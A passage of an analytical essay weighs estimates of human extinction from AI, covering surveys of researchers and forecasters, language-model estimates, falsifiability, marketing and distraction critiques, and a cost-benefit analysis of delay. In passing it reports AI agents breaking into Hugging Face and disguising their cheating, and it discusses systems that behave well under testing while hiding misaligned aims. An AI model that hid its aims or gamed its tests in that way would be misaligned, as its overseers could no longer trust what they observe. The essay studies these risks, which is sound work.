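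Multiplying the probabilities that each route to safety fails is the same method as multiplying the probabilities of each step to disaster. For example, the step "such systems become possible" is the same event as the failure of the technical plateau. A consistent person would therefore get the same answer both ways.

Most people aren't perfectly consistent. Someone who distrusts speculation might give any speculative claim a 30 percent chance. If we describe four steps that must all happen for disaster to occur, she will calculate a risk of 0.8 percent (0.3^4). If we instead describe four ways to survive, all of which must fail for disaster to occur, she will calculate a risk of 24 percent (0.7^4). Cappelen and colleagues see it as an advantage of their approach that sceptics have to explain how humanity will survive. This exposes assumptions that sceptics might otherwise leave unexamined,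 but it can't show that 24 percent is the better answer, and getting both answers mainly shows that her numbers are unreliable.

A list of steps usually describes only one route to disaster, so if its numbers are right, the true risk is at least as high as the result. Carlsmith's list, for example, leaves out deliberate misuse. A list of survival stories can overstate the risk, because humanity might survive in a way it omits. For instance, several hostile AI systems might keep one another in check, which Cappelen and colleagues treat as a special case of oversight. If a fifth story would save humanity a quarter of the time, the moderate optimist's risk would fall from 6.25 to 4.7 percent.

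Dependence between the stages can matter even more. Suppose that each of the four safeguards fails half the time. If they are independent, they all fail 6.25 percent of the time. But suppose AI is either hard to control, in which case each safeguard fails 90 percent of the time, or easy to control, in which case each fails 10 percent of the time. If both possibilities are equally likely, each safeguard still fails half the time overall, but all four fail about 33 percent of the time. If the first safeguard fails, AI is more likely to be hard to control, so the second's chance of failure rises from 50 to 82 percent.

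Someone who thinks the pessimist and the strong optimist are equally likely to be right should estimate the risk at 33 percent, rather than adopt the moderate optimist's 6.25 percent as a compromise. The same reasoning applies to steps to disaster. In both methods, people who treat related stages as independent will underestimate the risk.

Dependence can also reduce the risk, if the failure of one safeguard strengthens another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. Safety technology stops it, so nobody is frightened enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. If the safety technology had failed in 2030, there might have been a ban. In the extreme case, where a failure of oversight always led to an effective ban in time, oversight and the ban could never both fail.

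### What AI researchers think

Nobody can measure the chance that any of these safeguards will fail, so people often ask experts to estimate the chance of catastrophe instead. The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading venues. AI Impacts asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", without giving a deadline. Their median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

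According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026. It had collected the answers in December 2024, long before the attack on Hugging Face.

| | 2023 survey | December 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers included | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
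| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Even chance that machines do every task better than people by | 2047 | 2042 |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about an eighth. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5 and 10, so the median can jump when a few of them change their minds. Portfolio combines three versions of the question from the later survey, and in the combined figures 51 percent of respondents gave a probability of at least 10 percent. If only a few percent of the researchers had said 5 instead, the combined median would have been below 10.

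Many of the researchers who gave these numbers were hopeful about AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that in 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 percent still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes.

It's also unclear how firmly researchers hold these views. In the later survey, 83 percent considered AI-assisted false information a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, but only 46 percent said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern. That finding is compatible with the 10 percent median, because a researcher may think the danger is real but distant. Still, someone who had thought hard about a one-in-ten chance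 of losing everything would probably rank it among her main concerns.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania argues that outsiders can trust experts when they agree, but that this field "can't agree on anything". He points out that a quarter of the researchers in the December 2024 survey put the risk at 1 percent or less, while another quarter put it at 25 percent or more. He is right that the median doesn't represent a consensus. But most of these researchers seem to agree that the risk is more than 1 percent, which would be extraordinary for any other industry.

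Opinion may have shifted since then. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In December 2024, 34 percent had said they would be most optimistic with slower progress, and another 34 percent with faster progress. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked different questions. Researchers' preferences also depend on how much they value the benefits of AI, not just on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

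### What forecasters think

AI researchers know about AI, but most have no particular skill at predicting the future. "Superforecasters" are people who have repeatedly made unusually accurate predictions about events such as elections and wars, at least up to a few years ahead. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought superforecasters and experts together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and rewarded them for accuracy and for persuading one another.

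The median AI expert in the tournament gave about a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 0.4 percent. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and it didn't count disempowerment. These estimates are lower than those in the AI Impacts surveys partly because of that definition and the 2100 deadline.

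Months of argument did little to bring the two groups together, so the institute tried again in 2023 with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics. They spent eight weeks reading, discussing and looking for questions that would settle the disagreement. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. They found questions about the next few years whose answers would change some minds, but expected these answers to close only a small part of the gap.

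Much of the remaining disagreement was about how fast the world changes. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included terrible outcomes short of extinction, the sceptics' median was 30 percent and the worried group's was 40 percent. Many sceptics, then, weren't confident that humanity could live safely with advanced AI. They thought the danger would take centuries to arrive, or that people would have time to adapt. Evidence that AI is advancing quickly should therefore trouble them more than it troubles people who already expected it.

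The superforecasters in the tournament doubted that AI would kill everyone, but superforecasters still think it is likely to cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results of a panel in May and June 2026 that estimated the probability of AI causing an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62 percent, and the median superforecaster said 70 percent.

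The same distinction matters for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which the press has sometimes presented alongside estimates of extinction. Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI, using the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. The highest figure was 21.5 percent, for AI with dangerous capabilities. With practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent.

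Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million deaths would be horrifying, but would leave 99.99 percent of humanity alive. Hurricane Katrina met the financial threshold. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* mentions Saeri and colleagues' 10 percent estimate for a catastrophe just after Geoffrey Hinton's 10 percent estimate for the death of every human being. It gives the definition, but a reader who remembers only the numbers would think that the two estimates agree.

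### Do AI models provide a second opinion?

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of researchers. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The researchers' answers varied far more, with the middle 90 percent ranging from 0 to 70 percent. When given a list of four possible causes, the models chose loss of control over AI in 88 percent of their answers.

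This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the models learned from much of the same writing, including earlier surveys and famous people's estimates. About 18 percent of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and more may have relied on them without mentioning them. Companies also train their models to answer sensitive questions in similar ways. Kauk concludes that the answers aren't independent judgements and warns that they may give the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among people.

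Such agreement can be weak evidence when the models' errors are correlated. Under a standard formula, *n* equally reliable sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models would provide about as much information as two independent sources. Nobody has measured the correlation for this question, and it could well be higher.

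Kauk also found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical estimate was 7 percent among the cheapest models and about 13 percent among the most expensive. More capable models might be better at assessing the danger, or they might have retained more of what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers keep published estimates out of the training data. Until someone does that, the study is better evidence about what people have written than about the risk.

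### Numbers from individuals

Several researchers gave their own estimates in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports what Hinton told the BBC, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports the view of Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Klainerman (2026) cites two higher estimates but considers such predictions irresponsible.

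| Who | Probability of human extinction from AI | By when | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | Within ten years | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Within ten years | None |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Not specified | None |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Within three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

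Williams's 70 percent, which Klainerman takes from a news site, assumes no regulation (see the last column). Someone could accept that figure but think regulation is 80 percent likely and would reduce the risk to 5 percent. Her overall estimate would then be 18 percent (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 5), but the difference between her number and Williams's wouldn't mean that they disagree.

The period an estimate covers matters just as much. A 10 percent risk over ten years is about 1 percent a year, while 70 percent over three years is about 33 percent a year. Irving's 50 percent is hard to interpret because it might apply to this decade or to the next thousand years.

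These people came to public attention because they were worried. A researcher who thought the risk was 0.1 percent would have had little reason to announce it that week, and newspapers would have had little reason to print it. So the table is good evidence that some well-informed people are extremely worried, but it doesn't show how common their view is. Hinton himself said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

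### How much do the answers depend on the question?

In its later survey, AI Impacts asked about dates in two ways. Asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, respondents gave a median date of 2042 for an even chance. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave 2098. The two questions aren't identical, but it's hard to see what would keep people employed for 56 years after machines could do all their work better and for less money. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

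The questions about extinction have a similar problem. According to DailyAI, 37.8 to 51.4 percent of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the version of the question. One version asked only about catastrophes that happen because people can't control advanced AI. It should have produced a lower number than the broader question about AI in general, but its median was 10 percent, twice as high. A specific story about losing control is easier to imagine, and people often mistake what is easier to imagine for what is more likely.

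Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event answered almost the same question and gave an average of 50.5 percent before the event started. This isn't surprising, since they had chosen to attend an event about the danger, but it shows how far an estimate can move when the sample changes. The wording had also changed slightly, and more than two years had passed.

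The researchers in AI Impacts' surveys also chose to take part. About 10 percent of those invited to the later survey responded, and their average estimate was about 18 percent. The average for everyone invited would be less than 4 percent if the other 90 percent would have averaged 2 percent, and about 29 percent if they would have averaged 30 percent. In 2023 most groups of researchers were about equally likely to respond, which is somewhat reassuring, but within each group the people who worried about AI may still have been more willing to answer. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate the survey's method.

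Even if the survey sampled published researchers perfectly, it probably includes too few staff from frontier companies, who have seen the newest systems, because those companies publish less than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers may know something that the academics don't, but they may also have joined because they already expected AI to transform the world.

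### Is anyone good at predicting this?

We trust weather forecasters because it rains about 30 percent of the time when they give a 30 percent chance of rain. We have no such check for forecasts of human extinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), notes that even forecasts of when AGI will arrive lack a set of settled predictions that would show who is reliable. Any check on extinction forecasts would also favour forecasters who gave low probabilities, because people could only carry it out if humanity had survived.

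We can check past predictions of progress in AI, and many were too low. In 2016, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2061. By the end of 2024, they had moved that date 19 years earlier. Superforecasters haven't done any better. In the 2022 tournament, they gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave it 8.6 percent. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025.

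This is a good reason to distrust very low estimates that depend on AI advancing slowly, but it doesn't show that the highest estimates are right. The Forecasting Research Institute later checked the tournament's short-term predictions and found that the people who made more accurate ones were neither more nor less worried about extinction. Someone who correctly predicts fast progress could also still overestimate the danger, since a very capable system might be easy to control.

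The evidence doesn't support choosing either the experts' numbers or the superforecasters' over the other. Superforecasters have a proven skill, but they gained it on questions about familiar kinds of events that resolved within a few years. Experts know more about AI, but some entered the field because they already thought it dangerous. It seems unreasonable to be confident that the risk this century is below 0.1 percent, or that it is above 50 percent, but the surveys do little to narrow the range between those figures.

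### Should such numbers guide policy?

In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable for governments to use. They considered three ways to arrive at a probability:

- We can count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. But no species has ever built a machine more intelligent than itself, as far as anyone knows, and analogies such as gorillas and people are too loose to count.
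- We can calculate from a well-tested theory, as physicists do with the path of an asteroid. No such theory exists for the behaviour of superintelligent machines.
- We can rely on a person's judgement. This can work for people with a good record on similar questions, but nobody has a record on questions like this one.

They concluded that the numbers are guesses that look more scientific than they are. They also thought that a government that restricts people's actions owes them reasons they can examine, and that someone else's intuition isn't such a reason.

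This criticism is right about the precision of the estimates. Nobody has grounds for saying 10 percent rather than 7 or 15, and adding a decimal place doesn't make a guess more accurate. The criticism also applies to the four survival stories, because their inputs are as subjective as the result. Splitting a guess into four smaller ones still helps people see where they disagree.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement, but hiding it. A minister who decides that the danger isn't worth any precautions is treating it as improbable, whether or not she says so. If she said "less than one in a thousand", others could ask why she was so confident. In practice, saying that the probability can't be known often leads to the same decision as saying that it is zero, though it sounds more modest.

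The reply is correct, but a decision shows only that the minister puts the risk below some threshold, and she may not need to know how far below. If every serious estimate is on the same side of the threshold, she can decide without choosing between them. If the estimates fall on both sides, her decision depends on a number that nobody can supply, and she should admit this. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest in the second case.

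Sarma and colleagues suggest using forecasts of AGI to identify situations that a government should prepare for, as military planners prepare for an attack they think unlikely. They also recommend asking conditional questions, such as how a forecast would change under a different policy. A minister who hears only that the risk is 20 percent can't tell from that figure whether anything she does would reduce it.

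A low estimate can also depend on unstated conditions. A commenter on Hanania's article points out that some optimistic forecasters may be expecting governments to regulate AI before it becomes dangerous. In that case, their estimates would no longer apply if governments took them as a reason not to regulate.

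## Can the argument be tested, and does it distract from present harms?

Some critics think it is a mistake to argue about the probability of catastrophe, because a claim that nobody could prove wrong shouldn't be assigned a probability. Others say that talk of extinction, whether or not the risk is real, helps AI companies and draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests heavily in AI, called the claim that AI threatens human survival unscientific in his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", and asked what would falsify it. Heidy Khlaaf, who agrees with him about little else in AI policy, made the same complaint in September 2026. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. According to the institute's *Related Press*,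 she said that scientific claims have to be falsifiable "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments".

### What could prove it wrong?

Some forecasts of extinction are falsifiable. A forecast that AI will kill everybody by 2036 will be wrong if anyone is alive in 2037, but this test comes too late to be useful. A forecast with no date is worse, because it could never be refuted, however long humanity survives.

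Khlaaf and Andreessen are right that no experiment can settle in advance whether AI will cause extinction. But people often have to reason about disasters that haven't happened. Nobody has fought a full-scale nuclear war, yet strategists can predict many of its effects because they have measured explosions, studied burned cities and watched how smoke spreads. Their estimates of the death toll are uncertain, but they are based on evidence.

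We can treat Barrat's four premises the same way:

| Premise | What would raise confidence in it | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will exceed human ability | Progress keeps accelerating while the supply of chips and researchers doesn't | Progress stalls for years despite rising spending |
| Its goals may conflict with ours | More capable models break rules more often, even after training against it | Rule-breaking nearly disappears as models improve, in tests they can't recognise |
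| It could prevail | AI agents keep running for weeks while a prepared team tries to remove them | Ordinary defences reliably stop the best agents |
| Competition will bring it about before anyone can control it | A company releases a model that failed its own safety tests, because a rival is ahead | Rival companies obey binding limits that cost them money |

The METR study of Anthropic and the incidents of 2026 already bear on the first two rows. Khlaaf herself offered evidence on the third when she said of the Hugging Face attack that "ordinary security engineering would have stopped this well short" of the company's data. Testers could check this by having the same agents attack a well-defended copy of the system.

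Even these claims can be made untestable. Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough system would behave well until it no longer had to. If bad behaviour in a test confirms their fear and good behaviour is dismissed as pretence, no test result can count against it.

Under probability theory, passing and failing the same test can't both be evidence that a system is misaligned. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system is misaligned. She expects a misaligned system to pass her test 80 percent of the time, because it often hides its aims, and an aligned one to pass 99 percent of the time. If the system fails, her estimate should rise to about 95 percent. If it passes, her estimate should fall to about 45 percent, and after ten independent passes, to about 11 percent. If she thinks a misaligned system would also pass 99 percent of the time, the test is worthless and she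 needs a different one, such as an examination of the system's internal workings. Khlaaf's comparison with religion is fair for anyone whose confidence no possible test result could lower.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains little of the evidence its title leads readers to expect. They are not neutral, since they open by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. But they have a point, because Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain of the outcome and offer few predictions about what people would observe on the way there. The complaint is much weaker against Carlsmith, who expected small failures to come first and gave a probability for each step of his argument. The problem extends beyond one book, since Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential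 risk from AI and found many bold claims without much support.

### How much of the dispute could evidence settle?

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied what people said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used three language models to break each guest's argument into premises, and tried out the method on five interviews, including Andreessen's. Across the whole podcast, they found 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic arguments about extinction. They compared every optimistic argument with every pessimistic one to find the first point on which the two disagreed.

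That point was a claim about what causes what in about 37 percent of the disagreements, a forecast in 27 percent, a fact in 19 percent, a definition in 17 percent and a moral value in only about 1 percent. The last figure is unreliable because guests left more than 90 percent of their moral premises unstated. The language models filled them in with statements such as "humanity being destroyed is bad", and two speakers will naturally seem to share values if a model supplies them for both. A reliable figure that low would be encouraging, because evidence can't settle a dispute about values.

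The reconstructed arguments are still useful. One comes from Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who is about as sceptical of doom as Andreessen. He argues that AI will reach human level gradually, that engineers can control its behaviour through design, and that safeguards will improve along the way, as they did over decades with jet engines. People can check these claims as AI develops. The claim about control through design has looked weaker since the attack on Hugging Face.

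LeCun also thinks his opponents assume that superintelligence will appear suddenly and that intelligence brings a desire to dominate. Some of them do assume a sudden leap, but gradual disempowerment doesn't require one, and instrumental convergence doesn't require a desire to dominate. He has therefore refuted only some versions of the argument.

Truong and colleagues think that experiments or simulations could settle a few of the disagreements about causes, such as what regulation would achieve. They think evidence could only narrow the range of reasonable views on others, such as whether safeguards would hold, and would be of little help with a third group, including whether the danger comes from human misuse or from advanced AI itself. That last view seems too pessimistic. When AI agents break into a company that nobody told them to attack, that is evidence that misuse isn't the only danger.

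### Too clever and too stupid?

Andreessen also objects that the argument contradicts itself, because it requires a machine clever enough to destroy the world but too stupid to understand an instruction. On this view, a machine that understood what "eliminate cancer" meant wouldn't kill the patients.

This is a good objection to Barrat's cancer example and to other stories in which a machine misreads its orders. Today's models can infer that someone who wants to end cancer wants the patients to live. But understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A tax lawyer may understand what a legislature meant to tax and use that knowledge to help a client avoid the tax. Similarly, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to make their cheating look legitimate, which suggests they had some idea of what the testers would object to.

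Mowshowitz's account of GPT-6.2 Astra's trouble understanding users suggests that the combination is possible even if we take it literally. Andreessen could reply that a machine this bad at understanding people would struggle to manipulate or outwit them. He would probably be right, and a machine that resembles the lawyer is more dangerous.

Having a goal, in this argument, means only reliably acting to bring about some result. A chess program reliably acts to win, so it has a goal in this sense even though it isn't alive. The same reasoning answers Andreessen's claim, also in his essay, that AI has no goals because it isn't alive.

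### Who gains from the fear?

El Louadi (2025) makes both criticisms in *Humanity in the Age of AI*. He argues that nobody has observed an intelligence explosion in the sixty years since Good described one, and that fear of it works as an "ideological distraction" from the growing power of a few companies. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that three or four companies are gaining unprecedented power "in plain sight" while the public discusses science fiction. He takes the phrase "epistemic extortion" from Shoshana Zuboff, who popularised the term "surveillance capitalism" for the business of collecting and selling data about people's behaviour. Epistemic extortion is the way people come to accept present harms in order to prevent a future apocalypse. He adds that large companies can escape antitrust and privacy law by posing as the only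 ones able to keep AI safe.

His evidence against an intelligence explosion is weak, even apart from the fact that it stops in November 2025. One chart shows smooth progress without acceleration, but he calculated the line from the growth in computing power and a formula relating it to performance. The line would have looked just as smooth if AI had begun inventing better algorithms. Another chart shows yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, falling from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose. The gains had to shrink because the best models were already scoring near 90 percent by 2024.

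El Louadi also separates "observable" risks from "speculative" ones, and lists job loss as observable because more than 300 million jobs are "at risk". But "at risk" means that people might lose these jobs, so this is a forecast too.

His point about power is stronger. If four firms control 90 percent of computing power, as he says, that is worrying. But this concern supports the argument about survival more than it competes with it. A few unaccountable companies could cut corners on safety, and gradual disempowerment might begin with people depending on them. Anyone who fears these companies' power has a reason to restrain them, whether or not extinction is possible.

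The philosopher Émile Torres, a former member of the movement that studies existential risk, criticises the idea itself. In a 2024 paper, Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru traced the race to build AGI to a group of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. Torres objects to Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which covers the loss of humanity's potential as well as its extinction. On that definition, a disaster from which humanity recovers barely matters. Bostrom wrote that, for humankind as a whole, even the world wars were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Yet a world that never developed advanced technology could count as an existential catastrophe even if everyone in it lived well. Torres thinks the definition makes present suffering look trivial and gives people a reason to build the machines they fear.

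Torres raises a serious objection to treating a vast future population as more important than people alive today. But the case for worrying about extinction doesn't depend on Bostrom's definition, because the deaths of eight billion living people would be terrible by almost any moral standard. A reader who agrees with Torres can ignore humanity's lost potential and still worry about extinction and disempowerment.

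### Is doom a marketing strategy?

A company that warns its product could end the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares such warnings to Elon Musk's promotion of the hyperloop in 2013, which it says he used to block plans for a high-speed railway in California. It also notes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 didn't list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission was repeating the words of an open letter about extinction. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argued in Scientific American that AI companies "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Andreessen reached a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction, comparing AI executives who ask for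 regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition.

The timing fits the charge, but the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 could explain the change in officials' concerns just as well. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also attribute the surge of investment in AI to ChatGPT. They add that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. They cite a 2024 complaint in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from warning regulators about safety, which would make little sense if the company wanted to advertise the danger. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development, so these replies also come from an interested party.

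The podcast study provides a little independent evidence that warnings of doom are not mainly a sales pitch. If they were, we might expect executives to be gloomier than academics. Truong and colleagues found that executives were, if anything, less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI, though the difference was only marginally significant. Marketing could still be a motive, because a company can boast about danger in general while hiding its own failures.

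The danger could be real even if every company were exaggerating it for profit. Burglary is real, though companies that sell burglar alarms profit from fear of it. Companies' motives matter when we have only their word, as with Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does, but much less when outsiders can check the evidence, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI. Critics have motives too. Andreessen makes money from AI, and Barnett and his co-authors were defending their own work.

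### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other worries?

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to it. This assumes that talking about future catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested that assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

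Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

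The warnings did change minds about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings of *immediate* harms should have fallen:

| Effect of the existential warnings on ratings of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12 |
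| Their likelihood (1–10) | Not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact (1–10) | Not reported | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the large number of tests, only the rise of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that supports the critics, came very close to significance but didn't recur in the larger third study. Based on that study's figures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so if the warnings do make immediate harms seem less important, the effect is probably small. In every group of the third study, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

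These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but they measured the effect of a few minutes' reading, not years of news coverage. Participants could also rate both kinds of danger highly without having to choose between them, whereas a legislature has limited time and a charity has limited money. So the experiments can't show whether talk of extinction has changed what companies lobby for or which research gets funding. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes said only that the discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also leaves the question of institutions open. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

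Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence that politicians can still act on present harms while people are talking about extinction. In 2024, California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. These examples don't show whether politicians would have done more if people hadn't been talking about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs. Someone worried about present harms might want developers to spend their time removing biased and abusive material from training data, which might do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

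A direct test would compare how much money, staff and legislative time each kind of harm received before and after 2023. Even then, the two sides might disagree about the result. Suppose a legislature used to spend 100 hours a year on AI, 95 of them on present harms, and now spends 400 hours, 240 of them on present harms. The share of time spent on present harms has fallen from 95 to 60 percent, but the number of hours has more than doubled. Whether talk of extinction has reduced the time spent on present harms depends on how many of the 400 hours legislators would have spent on AI if nobody had mentioned it.

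## Does the risk justify slowing or stopping?

A government could accept that AI might wipe out humanity and still have good reasons not to slow its development. People risk their lives whenever they drive to work or have an operation, because they think the benefit is worth it. The decision depends on how much a policy would reduce the risk and how much people would lose because of it. A ban that only moved the work to secret military laboratories could deprive people of a great deal without making anyone safer.

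### Precaution and very small probabilities

The main argument for precaution is that extinction can't be undone. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by studying crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. A country that regulates AI too strictly, by contrast, can relax its rules the following year, so it seems reasonable to err on the side of going too slowly.

There is good reason to give irreversible losses extra weight, but a rule against ever risking one would forbid both building superintelligence and refusing to build it. The deaths of people waiting for a cure are also irreversible, and a permanent halt could itself be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

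Precaution also seems to let tiny probabilities outweigh everything else. Imagine a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10 quadrillion people in another universe if you refuse. You think there is one chance in a trillion that he can. That comes to 10,000 expected deaths, so apparently you should hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most of them think the reasoning goes wrong somewhere.

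Worrying about AI would be a case of Pascal's mugging if the probability of extinction were tiny and only a vast future population made it matter. But road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, and nobody thinks it fanatical to spend money preventing them. A one-in-7,000 chance of extinction has the same expected death toll, among people alive today, as a year of road accidents. The Pascal's mugging objection therefore has little force when the chance is above roughly one in 10,000, and a great deal when it is below one in a billion, where the expected toll is about eight people. The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.4 percent, which corresponds to about 33 million expected deaths.

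For a decision, though, the relevant probability is the amount by which a policy would reduce the risk. The objection would clearly not apply to a treaty that cut a 0.4 percent risk by a tenth, but it might apply to one person's letter to a newspaper.

### What would a year's delay be worth?

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that launching superintelligence now has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and that another year of safety work would cut this to 9.5 percent. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the delay would save an expected 41 million lives.

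About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save some of them if it didn't kill everyone first. If the chance that it doesn't is 90 percent, a one-year delay would lose an expected 54 million lives at most (90 percent of 60 million). Delay is better unless AI would save more than about three quarters of the people who would otherwise die in that year.

| Assumptions | Lives the delay saves | Lives the delay costs | Better choice |
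|---|---|---|---|
| AI would save 10% of those who die in a year | 41 million | 5 million | Delay |
| AI would save 50% | 41 million | 27 million | Delay |
| AI would save 90% | 41 million | 49 million | Launch |
| AI would save 90%, but the delay cuts the risk to 9% | 82 million | 49 million | Delay |
| AI would save 50%, and would also prevent a 0.3% chance that something else kills everyone during the year | 41 million | 49 million | Launch |
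| AI would save 90%, and each death in an extinction also counts as the loss of ten future people | 451 million | 49 million | Delay |

The years that new cures would take to reach patients make little difference, because a year's delay would push back the whole schedule by a year. How long the cures would keep people alive matters more. Most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave them another ten years each, while extinction took forty from the average person, delay would still be better even if AI saved all of them.

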